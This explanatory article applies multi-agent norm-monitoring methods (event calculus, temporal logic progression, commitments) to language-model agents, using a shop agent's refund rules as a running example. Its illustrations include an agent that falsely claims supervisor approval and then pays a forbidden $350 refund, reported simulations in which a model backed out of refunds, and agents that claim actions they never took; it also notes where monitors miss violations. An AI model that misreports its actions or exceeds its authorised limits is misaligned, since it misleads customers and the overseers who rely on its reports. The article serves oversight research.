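# Runtime norm monitoring from multi-agent systems research, applied to language-model agents

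## What is norm monitoring, and what would it watch in a language-model agent?

Norm monitoring is the automatic checking of a software agent's behaviour against the rules that apply to it. It comes from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that act on their own and interact with one another, such as bidders in an electronic auction or purchasing programs in a supply chain. Since the 1990s, researchers have developed formal ways to specify these programs' obligations to one another and to detect violations. Programmers built those agents largely by hand and had them exchange messages in formal languages. The customer-facing agents that companies now deploy run on large language models and write ordinary prose, so it is unclear how many of the older methods still work.

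In this field, a norm is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances, and the agent must be able to break it. An obligation requires an action and a prohibition forbids one. In the usual account, given in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015), an agent fulfils an obligation by doing the required action and violates it by not doing so, and the reverse holds for a prohibition. The paper treats everything as permitted by default, with obligations and prohibitions as the exceptions. Each norm also has a condition, and when the facts match it, the general rule produces an instance that applies to particular things, such as a specific order or customer.

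Take a shop whose service agent chats with customers, looks up orders, accepts returns, pays refunds and sends vouchers. The shop binds it by three norms:

- N1: The agent must not refund more than $200 unless a supervisor has already approved a refund for that order.
- N2: Once the agent accepts a return, it must pay the refund within 48 hours.
- N3: If the agent breaks N2, it must send the customer a voucher within 24 hours of the missed deadline.

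N1 is a prohibition with an exception, N2 is an obligation with a deadline, and N3 comes into force only after the agent has broken another rule. Real rules take similar shapes. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses must try to get Californian customers out of a chatbot loop and through to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back. A shop can also lose money over what its agent tells people. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented.

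### Why researchers let agents break rules

The shop could implement N1 with a payment tool that refuses any refund above $200 unless it finds an approval on file. Multi-agent researchers call this regimentation, which means making the forbidden action impossible. Enforcement leaves the action possible, watches for violations and responds to them. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits this distinction to Jones and Sergot, and prefers the word "regulation" to "enforcement". It remarks that a rule no agent can break looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

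Researchers first argued for enforcement on practical grounds. Noriega and colleagues give the example of ordinary commerce, where no marketplace can physically stop a seller from taking the money and failing to ship the goods. The agents in an open market belong to different owners, come and go as they like, and may be malicious or incompetent. *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, a 2004 set of guidelines by Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, assumes that an institution can neither observe nor control the internal state of the agents that enter it. Only someone with full control over an agent can prevent it from violating a norm, so everyone else has to define what a violation is, detect it and deal with it.

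Some researchers also think that a good norm should be breakable. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that a norm's importance becomes apparent when people decide to violate it. They give the example of a driver who speeds because his partner is about to give birth. People accept the violation without concluding that the speed limit should be abolished. Under a 2005 definition of the field, which Boella, Grossi and van der Torre repeat in a tutorial, agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms".

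The shop's rules can conflict even without an emergency. Suppose the agent accepts the return of a $350 coffee machine on Monday morning, and no supervisor works until Friday. The agent can pay on time and break N1, or wait and break N2, so no software can make both rules unbreakable. Under enforcement, the agent can follow N1, miss the Wednesday deadline and owe the customer a voucher by Thursday morning, which is roughly what a sensible human clerk would do.

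N2 is also hard to regiment for a simpler reason. A payment tool can reject a call, but when the agent does nothing, there is no call to reject. The shop could set a timer to pay every refund automatically at hour 47, but the timer would then be doing the agent's job, and it would pay fraudulent returns along with honest ones.

### What an outsider can record

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts in steps by calling tools and sending messages. A tool is a function, such as one that looks up an order or pays a refund. The model produces the function's name and arguments, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists customer service, software engineering and healthcare among the settings where such agents already work. Anthropic had one, an instance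 of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in its office. Claudius had a web search tool for finding products and an email tool for asking people to restock the fridge.

Such an agent could plausibly mishandle refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then backed out. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. Both simulations rewarded profit, so they are weak evidence about an agent instructed to serve customers, but they illustrate what a norm adds. Backing out of an accepted return would break N2 once 48 hours had passed. The $8.54 total doesn't show a violation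 by itself, because without a rule on when a refund is due, nobody can tell whether the agent withheld refunds dishonestly or received few valid claims.

An agent's trace is the ordered record of what it did. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) define it as the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. Their monitors read only the trace, not the model's internal reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) focuses on the tool calls, on the grounds that reasoning affects the outside world only through them. That is a little too narrow for the shop, because the agent may accept a return in a chat message without calling a tool, and the customer will reasonably expect the shop to honor it.

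An observer can sometimes read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In the simulations of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the checker that works during the run receives only the agents' actions, while the checker that labels violations afterwards, for evaluation, also receives their written reasoning. According to the paper, the first checker is limited to actions because a real platform can audit posts and messages but has no access to each agent's private reasoning. A company running its own model might have that access, but a marketplace full of other people's agents would not.

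A language-model agent whose internals can't be inspected, but whose interactions with the world pass through a boundary where they can be recorded, is very close to what the 2004 guidelines assumed. Dignum and Dignum strongly emphasize this resemblance. They argue that multi-agent researchers have studied autonomy, coordination and accountability for decades, and that builders of language-model agents risk reinventing the answers. They are defending their own field (Frank Dignum co-wrote the 2004 guidelines), though they also concede that it has communicated its results poorly.

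*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the older definitions do not carry over to language models, because research on normative multi-agent systems presupposes a designed cognitive mechanism inside each agent. That assumption is reasonable when the experimenter builds the agents, but with language models, as with animals, the researcher may not know what mechanism is at work. This is a serious problem for explaining how a group of language models comes to share a norm, or for determining whether a model "decides" to follow one in the sense of the 2005 definition. It matters much less for monitoring from outside. A monitor can find that the agent paid $350 without an approval by checking the payment and approval records, without knowing why the agent did it.

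The comparison fails in two other ways. The shop chose its agent's tools and can rewrite them, so it has more room for regimentation than the host of an open market had. Messages have also become harder to interpret. Older agents used languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which fixed the meaning of each type of message as well as its syntax. In Dignum and Dignum's example, one personal agent could ask another whether it already knew a guest's arrival time, which was a different type of request from asking it to find out. The two are easy to confuse in plain English, and the second agent might well contact the guest when it was only asked what it already knew.

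### From written policy to response

A norm-monitoring system must link a written policy to a formal rule, the rule to events, the events to a verdict, and the verdict to a response. An event is a typed fact extracted from the trace, such as refund(order 17, $350), that can appear in a formal rule. The monitor is a program that reads events as they arrive and reports whether each norm is fulfilled, violated or still undecided. An audit runs the same check later, on a stored log.

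Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues worked through a complete example from organ transplant regulations. The policy forbids assigning an organ to a recipient before checking that the two are compatible, and the formal rule defines a violation as an assignment without a completed check. When an assignment is about to start, the platform raises an alarm, and an enforcing agent looks for the check. If it is missing, the response is to inform the board, halt the assignment, log the incident, and resume once the check is done. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, builds much the same sequence for agents based on language models. Adapters convert the agent's activity into events in a common format, monitors return verdicts, and a policy picks a reaction such as allowing or blocking a call. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise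 separate monitoring observable behaviour from judging what kind of disobedience occurred and from deciding how to respond.

For the shop, a short trace about the coffee machine might run as follows. The supervisor never approves anything.

| Time | In the trace | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent tells the customer to send the machine back | return_accepted(order 17) | N2 undecided; refund due by Wednesday 10:00 |
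| Tuesday 15:00 | The agent tells the customer that a supervisor has approved the refund | none | no change |
| Tuesday 15:01 | The agent calls the refund tool for $350, and the tool reports payment | refund(order 17, $350) | N2 fulfilled, N1 violated |

The same payment fulfils one norm and violates another. The Tuesday message produces no approval event because, as Ferrando puts it, a model's statement that an action is approved is not approval evidence. That evidence has to come from wherever supervisors record their decisions.

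An audit on Friday would reach the same verdicts as a monitor running on Tuesday, but only after the money had gone. To stop the payment, the monitor has to receive the call before the tool runs it. The trace would then show an attempted refund and no payment. Ferrando wants both recorded, because the attempt belongs in the audit history even though it had no effect.

The older research focused mostly on how to decide whether a sequence of events breaks a given rule. It produced temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing the order of events in time, and algorithms that evaluate their formulas over a stream of events. This part now works well. When Kekatos and colleagues ran four monitors over 483 recorded attacks on language-model agents, using the same rules and events, all four flagged the same 347 attacks. The monitors are not fully independent, since one is a formally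 verified kernel of another. Their agreement is evidence that the verdicts were computed correctly, but not that the rules were the right ones or that the events accurately recorded what happened.

Dantas and colleagues place the bottleneck earlier, in translating the written policy into a formal rule. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. This matters more to a company with three hundred norms than to a shop with three, where a person can write the formulas. Even that person has to settle questions the policy leaves open. For example, N1 forbids a refund above $200 without approval but does not address two refunds of $150 for the same order.

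Criado and Such criticize most earlier proposals for assuming that a monitor can observe every action. Observation costs money, so traffic authorities put speed cameras in a few critical places rather than on every road, and some actions happen where the monitor has no view. The monitor also has to classify the actions it observes. The alarm in the transplant example works only for actions listed in the institution's ontology, its agreed vocabulary of possible events, with instructions for monitoring each one. Noriega and colleagues describe the link between an action and its institutional meaning as a "counts-as" relation. Handing over an object counts as a sale only in the right setting, for instance when the seller owns it. In an auction house built for software agents, the designers could settle such questions once, because agents could bid only by sending a bid.

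A tool call comes fairly close to that. In one recorded attack, Kekatos and colleagues reduce four calls, named search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete, to an approval followed by a destructive action, and drop the two harmless look-ups. This reduction relies mostly on the calls' names. Free text has no such names, and *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) lists mapping a model's sentences back to actions as an open challenge. The Monday message about the coffee machine starts the 48-hour clock only if somebody has decided beforehand that such a message counts as accepting a return and the software recognises it. Otherwise, N2 never comes into force for order 17, and the monitor reports no violation however long the customer waits.

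## How does a monitor decide that an obligation has been met or broken?

If the software has extracted the right events, the Monday message about the coffee machine counts as accepting a return. The monitor also needs a version of each norm that it can compare with those events. In multi-agent research this is usually a record with a few fields. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues) uses five: the type of norm, the condition that activates it, the condition the agent must bring about or maintain, the condition under which the norm expires, and the agents it applies to. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) uses a narrower record, in which one action triggers the norm and another is required or forbidden. The other fields are the type, a deadline counted from the end of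 the triggering action, and a penalty.

The shop's three norms fit this format easily:

| Norm | Type | Comes into force when | Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Prohibition | the shop opens an order | refunding more than $200 on that order | until a supervisor approves a refund for it |
| N2 | Obligation | the agent accepts a return | refunding that order | 48 hours after acceptance |
| N3 | Obligation | the agent breaks N2 | sending the customer a voucher | 24 hours after the missed deadline |

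Each record produces a separate instance for every order it applies to, and the monitor must compute each instance's deadline. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) uses the rule that anyone who drives into Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours. Each entry into the area creates a separate obligation, with its own debtor and a deadline computed from the time of entry. A monitor with a single N2 record for the whole shop could not match each refund to its return.

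A norm is inactive until its condition becomes true, which creates an active instance of the norm. If the agent performs the required act before the deadline, the instance is fulfilled. If the deadline comes first, it is violated. Either way, the instance then expires and is no longer in force. A prohibition is fulfilled if its period ends without the forbidden act.

Researchers disagree about whether prohibitions need separate treatment. Modgil and colleagues record a prohibition on doing something as an obligation not to do it. Fornara and colleagues object that a single act can fulfil an obligation, while refraining once does not fulfil a prohibition. In their example, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release, so a librarian who turns down one borrower must still refuse any others until then. N1 has no end date, so the agent must keep complying with it indefinitely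 unless a supervisor lifts it.

### Moving a marker around a network

Modgil and colleagues represent the life cycle as a network of five nodes: abstract, activated, violated, not violated and expired. Each arrow between nodes has a condition. The monitor keeps a copy of the network for every active instance and moves the instance along an arrow when incoming reports match that arrow's condition. The design first appeared in the 2009 paper *A Framework for Monitoring Agent-Based Normative Systems*, which the later paper extends.

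An obligation counts as fulfilled if it expires from "not violated" and as broken if it expires from "violated"; the network has no "fulfilled" node. For this to work, the record's condition includes the time limit. For N2, the condition would be "the agent has paid the refund, or no more than 48 hours have passed since it accepted the return". This condition is true for the first 48 hours, so the instance stays in "not violated" during that time. The condition becomes false if the 48 hours pass without a payment.

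At that moment the monitor could follow either of two arrows, because the missed deadline both violates the norm and ends it. The monitor has to try the arrow to "violated" first. Otherwise the instance would expire straight from "not violated", and the monitor would report every missed refund as paid. Modgil and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic warden who must ticket an illegally parked car or call a tow truck before leaving the scene. If he leaves without doing either, a monitor that checked for expiry first would report that he had met his obligation.

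The program runs in a loop. It takes a report from a queue, adds it to a store, creates an instance of any norm whose activation condition now holds, and then checks the arrows of all existing instances. When an instance changes state, the program notifies a manager program, which can impose a sanction. The researchers tested this on a contract that gave a service site called Heathhedge seven days to repair an aircraft engine, with each day shortened to a minute. Heathhedge received the order at 13:00. In one run it reported the repair at 13:04, and the monitor recorded the obligation as fulfilled and expired. In another it reported nothing, and at 13:08 the monitor recorded a violation, followed by expiry. The test used only four scripted scenarios, which show that the mechanism runs but not how often it would go wrong in a real contract.

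Every arrow also specifies who may report its condition. Suppose a buyer must pay a supplier. If the monitor relies on the supplier to report the payment, the supplier can keep quiet and get the buyer punished. If it accepts a message from the buyer, the buyer can falsely claim to have paid. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what counts as payment and on a trusted observer, such as a bank, to report it. The engine scenario doesn't follow this advice, as the paper acknowledges, because Heathhedge could send the "repaired" message without repairing the engine. The shop agent's message about a supervisor's approval was the same kind of unsupported claim.

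### Facts that events switch on and off

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed as a general way to reason about time, stores less structure and derives more. Its basic ingredients are events and *fluents*, which are facts that can hold for a while and then stop. A program in the event calculus uses a few predicates:

- happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- initiates(e, f, t): event e makes fluent f start to hold.
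- terminates(e, f, t): event e makes fluent f stop holding.
- holds_at(f, t): fluent f holds at time t, because an earlier event initiated it and nothing has terminated it since.

Suppose a supervisor approves a refund for order 18 on Monday at 11:00. That event initiates the fluent approved(18). When the agent pays $350 on order 17 at noon, the monitor looks for approved(17), finds that no event has initiated it, and reports a violation of N1.

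The status of a norm can itself be a fluent. In Elakehal, Montali and Padget's *Run-time Verification of MSMAS Norms Using Event Calculus*, each instance is pending, satisfied or violated at any given time, and rules govern the changes. Adapted to N2, with Ta as the time of acceptance, two of them would be:

- A pending instance becomes satisfied if the agent pays the refund at time T and T ≤ Ta + 48 hours.
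- A pending instance becomes violated if it is still pending at a time T > Ta + 48 hours.

The second rule is difficult to apply in practice because fluents change only when events happen, and a missed refund is the absence of an event. If the shop's trace records no events from Monday noon to Thursday morning, a monitor that runs only when the agent does something will not register a Wednesday deadline until Thursday, and will start timing N3 almost a day late. Fornara and colleagues create a time event for the deadline as soon as the obligation comes into force, so the monitor receives the passing of the deadline like any other event. Modgil and colleagues get the same effect by treating a calendar as one more observer.

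Somebody must also decide whether an action exactly at the deadline counts as on time. In one of Modgil and colleagues' examples, the informal record gives a buyer "less than 7 days", but the formal version allows up to and including the seventh day. The shop's formula above counts a refund at exactly 48 hours as on time.

The event calculus suits audits because it keeps the history of events. An auditor can ask on Friday whether order 17 had an approval at noon on Monday, and the answer is the same even if a supervisor approved it on Thursday.

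### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes a whole pattern of behaviour in one formula. It treats a trace as a sequence of steps and lists the basic statements, called propositions, that are true at each step. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies", it has operators for time:

- *next* φ: φ holds at the following step.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
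- *eventually* φ: φ holds now or at some later step. This is short for "true until φ".
- *always* φ: φ holds now and at every later step. This is short for "not eventually not φ".

Without its deadline, N2 is "always (accepted implies eventually refunded)", or □(accepted → ◇refunded) in logical notation. Plain LTL cannot refer to a particular order, so the monitor needs a copy of the formula for each order, with "accepted" and "refunded" referring only to that order.

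LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but a monitor observes only the beginning of one. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, build on an established solution with three verdicts. Given the events so far, a formula is *satisfied* if it is true of every possible infinite continuation, *violated* if it is false of every one, and *undecided* otherwise. They describe "undecided" as the absence of a truth value, so it does not mean partial compliance.

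A definite verdict is permanent because the definition covers every continuation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) present this as a formal result. If the agent misses the 48-hour deadline and pays on Thursday, the payment may matter to the customer, but it cannot reverse the verdict on N2.

The definition also means that a monitor can never reach a verdict on some reasonable rules. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) explain why in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, using the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant, which has the same form as N2 without its deadline. The monitor cannot report a violation even after a customer has waited a year for a refund, because the agent could still pay tomorrow. Nor can it report satisfaction if the agent has paid every refund so far, because the agent could accept another return tomorrow and never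 pay. The lecture notes call a sequence of events "ugly" when no extension of it can settle whether the rule is met or broken, and for this rule even the empty sequence is ugly.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

A monitor can reach these verdicts without searching through infinite continuations. In the method called *progression*, it rewrites the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor language-model agents, and illustrate the kind of rule they have in mind with a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The rewriting rules are short:

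- A proposition becomes "true" if it holds at this step and "false" if it doesn't.
- "Always φ" becomes "φ, rewritten for this step, and always φ".
- "Eventually φ" becomes "φ, rewritten for this step, or eventually φ".
- "φ until ψ" becomes "ψ, rewritten for this step; or else φ, rewritten for this step, and φ until ψ".
- "And", "or" and "not" stay where they are, and the monitor rewrites the parts they connect.

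If the result simplifies to "true", the monitor reports satisfaction, and if it simplifies to "false", it reports a violation. Anything else is undecided. Let R stand for the whole rule "always (accepted implies eventually refunded)", applied to order 17. Three events change it as follows:

| Event | After rewriting | After simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the return of order 17 | (true implies (false or eventually refunded)) and R | eventually refunded, and R |
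| A supervisor approves a refund for order 18 | (false or eventually refunded) and (false implies …) and R | eventually refunded, and R |
| The agent refunds order 17 | (true or eventually refunded) and (false implies …) and R | R |

The agent takes on an obligation in the first row, still has it in the second and fulfills it in the third, which returns the monitor to its initial state. No sequence of events can turn R into "false", because "eventually refunded" either becomes true or stays the same at each step. R can't become "true" either, because a new copy of it remains after every step.

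A deadline makes violations of R detectable. Amara and colleagues study logics such as metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL's operators, and they give a test that uses only the text of a formula. The test is to write the formula using "until" and count how many negations each "until" without a time limit falls under. If every count is odd, a monitor can detect every violation, and if every count is even, it can detect every satisfaction. In this form, R is "not (true until (accepted and not (true until refunded)))". The outer "until" falls under one negation and the inner one under two, so neither guarantee applies. Adding "within 48 hours" to the refund gives the inner "until" a time limit, so it no longer counts. Only the outer one is left, under one negation, so the monitor can detect every late refund. It still can't declare the rule permanently satisfied, because there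 may always be another return.

Progression also handles time limits, since the monitor only has to subtract the time that has passed. If a refund is due within 48 hours at 09:30 on Monday, it is due within 45.5 hours at noon. If the time runs out before the refund is made, the requirement becomes "false". *A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* (Cranefield, 2005) proposed a rule language based on a temporal logic with measured time, and a progression algorithm to check compliance with the rules.

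A monitor that rewrites formulas correctly can still miss a verdict if its simplifier is weak. Amjad and colleagues give the example of "next a, or next not a", which is true whatever happens. A program that simplifies only the surface of the formula will leave it undecided for one more step. To match the definition of the verdicts exactly, the simplifier would have to recognise every formula that is bound to be true or false, which can be slow. The formula can also grow exponentially in bad cases. Alamdari and colleagues accept an incomplete simplifier, citing earlier researchers who found that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. Their program can therefore be late with a verdict, but they prove that any verdict it gives is correct, provided that the events themselves are correct.

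A stronger simplifier is useful when norms conflict. In the earlier coffee machine example, "no large refund before approval", "refund within 48 hours" and "no approval before Friday" could not all hold. A monitor that checks each norm separately reports no problem until the agent breaks one. A monitor that combined all three statements in one formula, and tested whether any continuation could still satisfy it, could report on Monday morning that a violation was unavoidable.

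*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of test into progression and compares the result with the standard method, which compiles the formula in advance into an automaton, a fixed set of states with a transition for every possible event. R needs only two states: "refund owed" and "nothing owed". For long formulas the automaton can be enormous, and the automaton method timed out often enough that progression handled 18% more of the benchmarks. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more. Where both methods finished, the automaton was about twice as fast. On formulas with arithmetic, progression was faster and succeeded more often.

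A shop with three norms could use either method. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because a person can read the leftover formula and the shop can add a norm without recompiling anything. The two papers share two authors, Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith, so their support for progression is not quite independent, though the benchmark results also favour it for large formulas.

Winkler and colleagues also change the verdicts, because they assume that every trace eventually ends. At each step, their monitor checks whether the formula would be true if the trace stopped there and whether any continuation could change that. It then gives one of four verdicts: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated or permanently violated. R is "currently violated" as soon as the agent accepts a return, and "currently satisfied" once it pays. This is useful to an auditor examining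 a closed business, since the last verdict is final, but it would be unfair to an agent that accepted a return ten minutes before somebody exported the log. Amjad and colleagues prefer to keep infinite traces for this reason, since the system continues after observation stops. Their view seems better for a shop that is still trading, and it makes writing a deadline into every obligation more important.

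### Two returns, step by step

The following trace changes the times for order 17, still worth $350, and adds a second return, order 21, worth $40. The monitor keeps a separate formula for each norm and order. For N1, the formula is "no refund above $200 until approved, or no refund above $200 ever". Approval makes it true, a refund above $200 without approval makes it false, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The table shows in plain words what the monitor has stored after each event.

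| Time | Event | Stored for order 17 | Stored for order 21 | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday 09:00 | none | N1: no refund above $200 until approved | N1: no refund above $200 until approved | none |
| Monday 09:00 | return_accepted(order 17) | N1 as before; N2: refund by Wednesday 09:00 | N1 as before | none |
| Monday 09:30 | return_accepted(order 21) | N1 and N2 as before | N1 as before; N2: refund by Wednesday 09:30 | none |
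| Monday 11:00 | approved(order 18) | N1 and N2 as before | N1 and N2 as before | N1 satisfied for order 18 |
| Monday 12:00 | refund(order 17, $350) | nothing | N1 and N2 as before | **Order 17: N1 violated, N2 fulfilled** |
| Wednesday 09:30 | deadline passes | nothing | N1 as before; N3: voucher by Thursday 09:30 | **Order 21: N2 violated** |
| Thursday 08:00 | voucher(order 21) | nothing | N1 as before | **Order 21: N3 fulfilled** |

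A transition network and an event-calculus program would reach the same verdicts on this trace. The network would store each instance's current node and the reports received, while the program would store the events and compute each norm's status from them. In all three methods, the monitor must feed its own Wednesday verdict back in as an event, because N3 comes into force only when the agent has broken N2.

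The approval at 11:00 is the event most likely to make a poorly specified monitor miss the violation. If the proposition were "a supervisor has approved a refund", it would be true at noon and the $350 payment would pass. The monitor detects the violation only because it distinguishes order 17 from order 18.

The same approval is probably also the best clue to what went wrong, since the agent may have confused the two orders. Yet the monitor's explanation might omit it. The program by Alamdari and colleagues supports each verdict with a list of the steps at which the formula changed, and the approval for order 18 didn't change the formula for order 17. Modgil and colleagues noticed a similar gap in their own monitor, which explains a violation by the arrow it followed. In their example, a service site might order a part from a forbidden manufacturer because the permitted one had run out,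 but the explanation would leave out the message about the shortage. They proposed searching the other observations for such circumstances, but left that for future work.

Permanent verdicts cause a different problem if the shop uses one formula for all its orders. The formula would become "false" on Wednesday at 09:30 and stay false, so the monitor could never report another late refund. Alamdari and colleagues have a version of their program that restores the original formula after each verdict and continues monitoring. But the original formula contains no record of refunds that the agent still owes to other customers, so the monitor would lose track of them after a reset. Using a separate formula for each order avoids this problem.

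By Thursday morning the monitor lists no unmet obligation for order 21, although the customer still has not received the $40. N2 expired when the agent broke it, and N3 required only a voucher. The engine-repair obligation has the same gap, since it expires after seven days whether or not anyone has repaired the engine. If the shop wants the agent to pay late rather than never, it has to add a norm that requires late payment. That norm needs its own deadline because, as Fornara and colleagues note, an agent cannot violate an obligation without one.

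## How are promises tracked, and do language-model agents keep theirs?

By Thursday morning, none of the shop's norms required anyone to pay the $40 for order 21. Suppose the customer complains and the agent replies, "Send me the drop-off receipt and I'll refund your $40 by noon tomorrow." This promise obliges the agent to refund the customer if the receipt arrives, even though none of the three norms mentions drop-off receipts. Multi-agent researchers call this a commitment. Unlike the shop's norms, which are written in advance, a commitment arises during a conversation, and the person who receives it has a say in what happens to it.

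*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment as a relation with four parts. The *debtor* makes the commitment to the *creditor*, and the *discharge condition* is what the debtor must bring about. The *context* is a group to which both belong, and its conventions apply to the commitment. The group also settles disputes about the commitment. In the example, the debtor is the service agent, the creditor is the customer, the discharge condition is the refund, and the context is the shop, or an online marketplace if the shop sells through one. Singh's later retrospective, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, adds an *antecedent*, the condition that must hold before the debtor has to act, which in the example is the arrival of the receipt.

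The creditor need not be the person who benefits. In one of Singh's examples, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The customer gets the package, but the merchant is the creditor. This matters because the theory gives each party different powers:

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | The debtor, for instance by promising or by taking on a role |
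| Discharge | The commitment succeeds | The debtor, by bringing about the condition |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's policies |
| Release | The commitment ends without success or failure | The creditor or the context |
| Delegate | A new debtor takes over | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | A new creditor takes over | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context |

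The debtor can create a commitment just by speaking but usually cannot discharge one that way. Saying "I've refunded you" leaves the refund outstanding until the money moves. The 1999 paper lets the new debtor or the context delegate a commitment, while the retrospective gives that power to the existing debtor. Under the later wording, the shop's agent could pass its promise to a human colleague who had never agreed to it, so a shop would have to choose which rule to use.

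Ordinary rules can also be treated as commitments. Singh treats "ought" as a commitment to the group itself, which the debtor may not cancel. N1, the ban on large refunds without approval, has this form. The agent owes it to the shop, so a customer who writes "don't bother asking your supervisor" does not release the agent from it.

### Public promises instead of private beliefs

Earlier agent languages, such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, defined messages by what the sender believed and intended, so whether "I'll refund you" is a real promise depends on whether the agent intends to pay. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that nobody can verify this without access to the agent's internals. Even with access, he argues, the existing theories could not determine a unique set of beliefs and intentions. He also thinks the approach misdescribes communication,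 which is public. For example, a person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even if they didn't mean to.

Singh's alternative defines a message by the commitments it creates. Someone who makes a promise commits to three things: that the promised act will happen, that they intend to do it, and that they are able to make it happen. The intention is still hard to check, but an outsider can use the payment records to check whether the act happened, and the agent's list of tools to check whether the agent was able to make it happen.

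Liu (2026), in *The Civilization Framework*, writes that the first generation of agent languages died out partly because their definitions were unverifiable, their infrastructure was heavy, and they fit poorly with the web. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, still describe trade as a set of commitments. A seller's offer creates a commitment, and the buyer's acceptance commits the buyer to pay and the seller to supply the goods.

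Singh could assume that every message carried a label such as "promise" or "inform". But when a language-model agent writes "I'll look into that for you", someone must decide whether that is a promise. The commitment approach avoids guessing at the agent's intentions, but it still requires interpreting its words.

### One promise from start to finish

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives a life cycle for commitments. A new commitment is *conditional* until its antecedent comes true, and then it is *detached*, which means that the debtor owes the act outright. The promise about order 21 might go as follows:

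| Time | Event | State |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00 | The agent promises to refund $40 by noon on Friday if the customer sends the receipt | Conditional |
| Thursday 14:00 | The customer sends the receipt | Detached |
| Thursday 16:00 | The customer's flatmate writes that she no longer wants the money | Still detached |
| Friday 12:00 | The deadline passes without a refund | Violated |

A refund before noon on Friday would have made the commitment *satisfied*, even if the agent had paid before the receipt arrived, because Singh does not require the two events to happen in any particular order. If the customer had never sent the receipt, the commitment would have *expired*. If she had told the agent to forget about the money, the commitment would have been *terminated*, with no blame to anyone. If the agent had withdrawn before 14:00, that would also have terminated the commitment, but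 withdrawing later would have violated it.

The formula-rewriting method from the previous section can handle the receipt and the deadline. The flatmate's message is harder, because the same words from the customer would have ended the promise. A monitor therefore has to record who sent each message and what powers that person has over the promise. It can then apply Singh's test, under which an agent complies if no interaction ends with it as the debtor of a detached commitment that it has not discharged.

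### Promises that the agent cannot carry out

Two studies from October 2026 apply these ideas to language models. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) examine whether an agent can do what it promises. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user sends another message, so it won't send the reminder. They call a promise *empty* if neither the agent's tools nor the software running the agent could carry it out. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can tell whether a promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it.

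A promise can be empty because the agent lacks the tool to keep it ("I'll email you the summary"), because the agent won't be running at the right time, or because it commits a person it has no way to instruct ("a colleague will call you back"). The study also counts two related failures. In one, the agent claims to have done something it never did, such as setting a reminder. In the other, it has a suitable tool and promises to act later, but doesn't make the tool call that would arrange it.

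The shop's agent could easily make the second kind of empty promise. Suppose it can pay refunds but runs only when a customer writes. If it accepts a return on Monday and promises the money by Wednesday, it has no way to start itself again to send the payment. A monitor of N2 would report the missed refund on Wednesday, but a check of the configuration could report the problem on Monday, when the agent could still pay immediately or tell the customer the truth.

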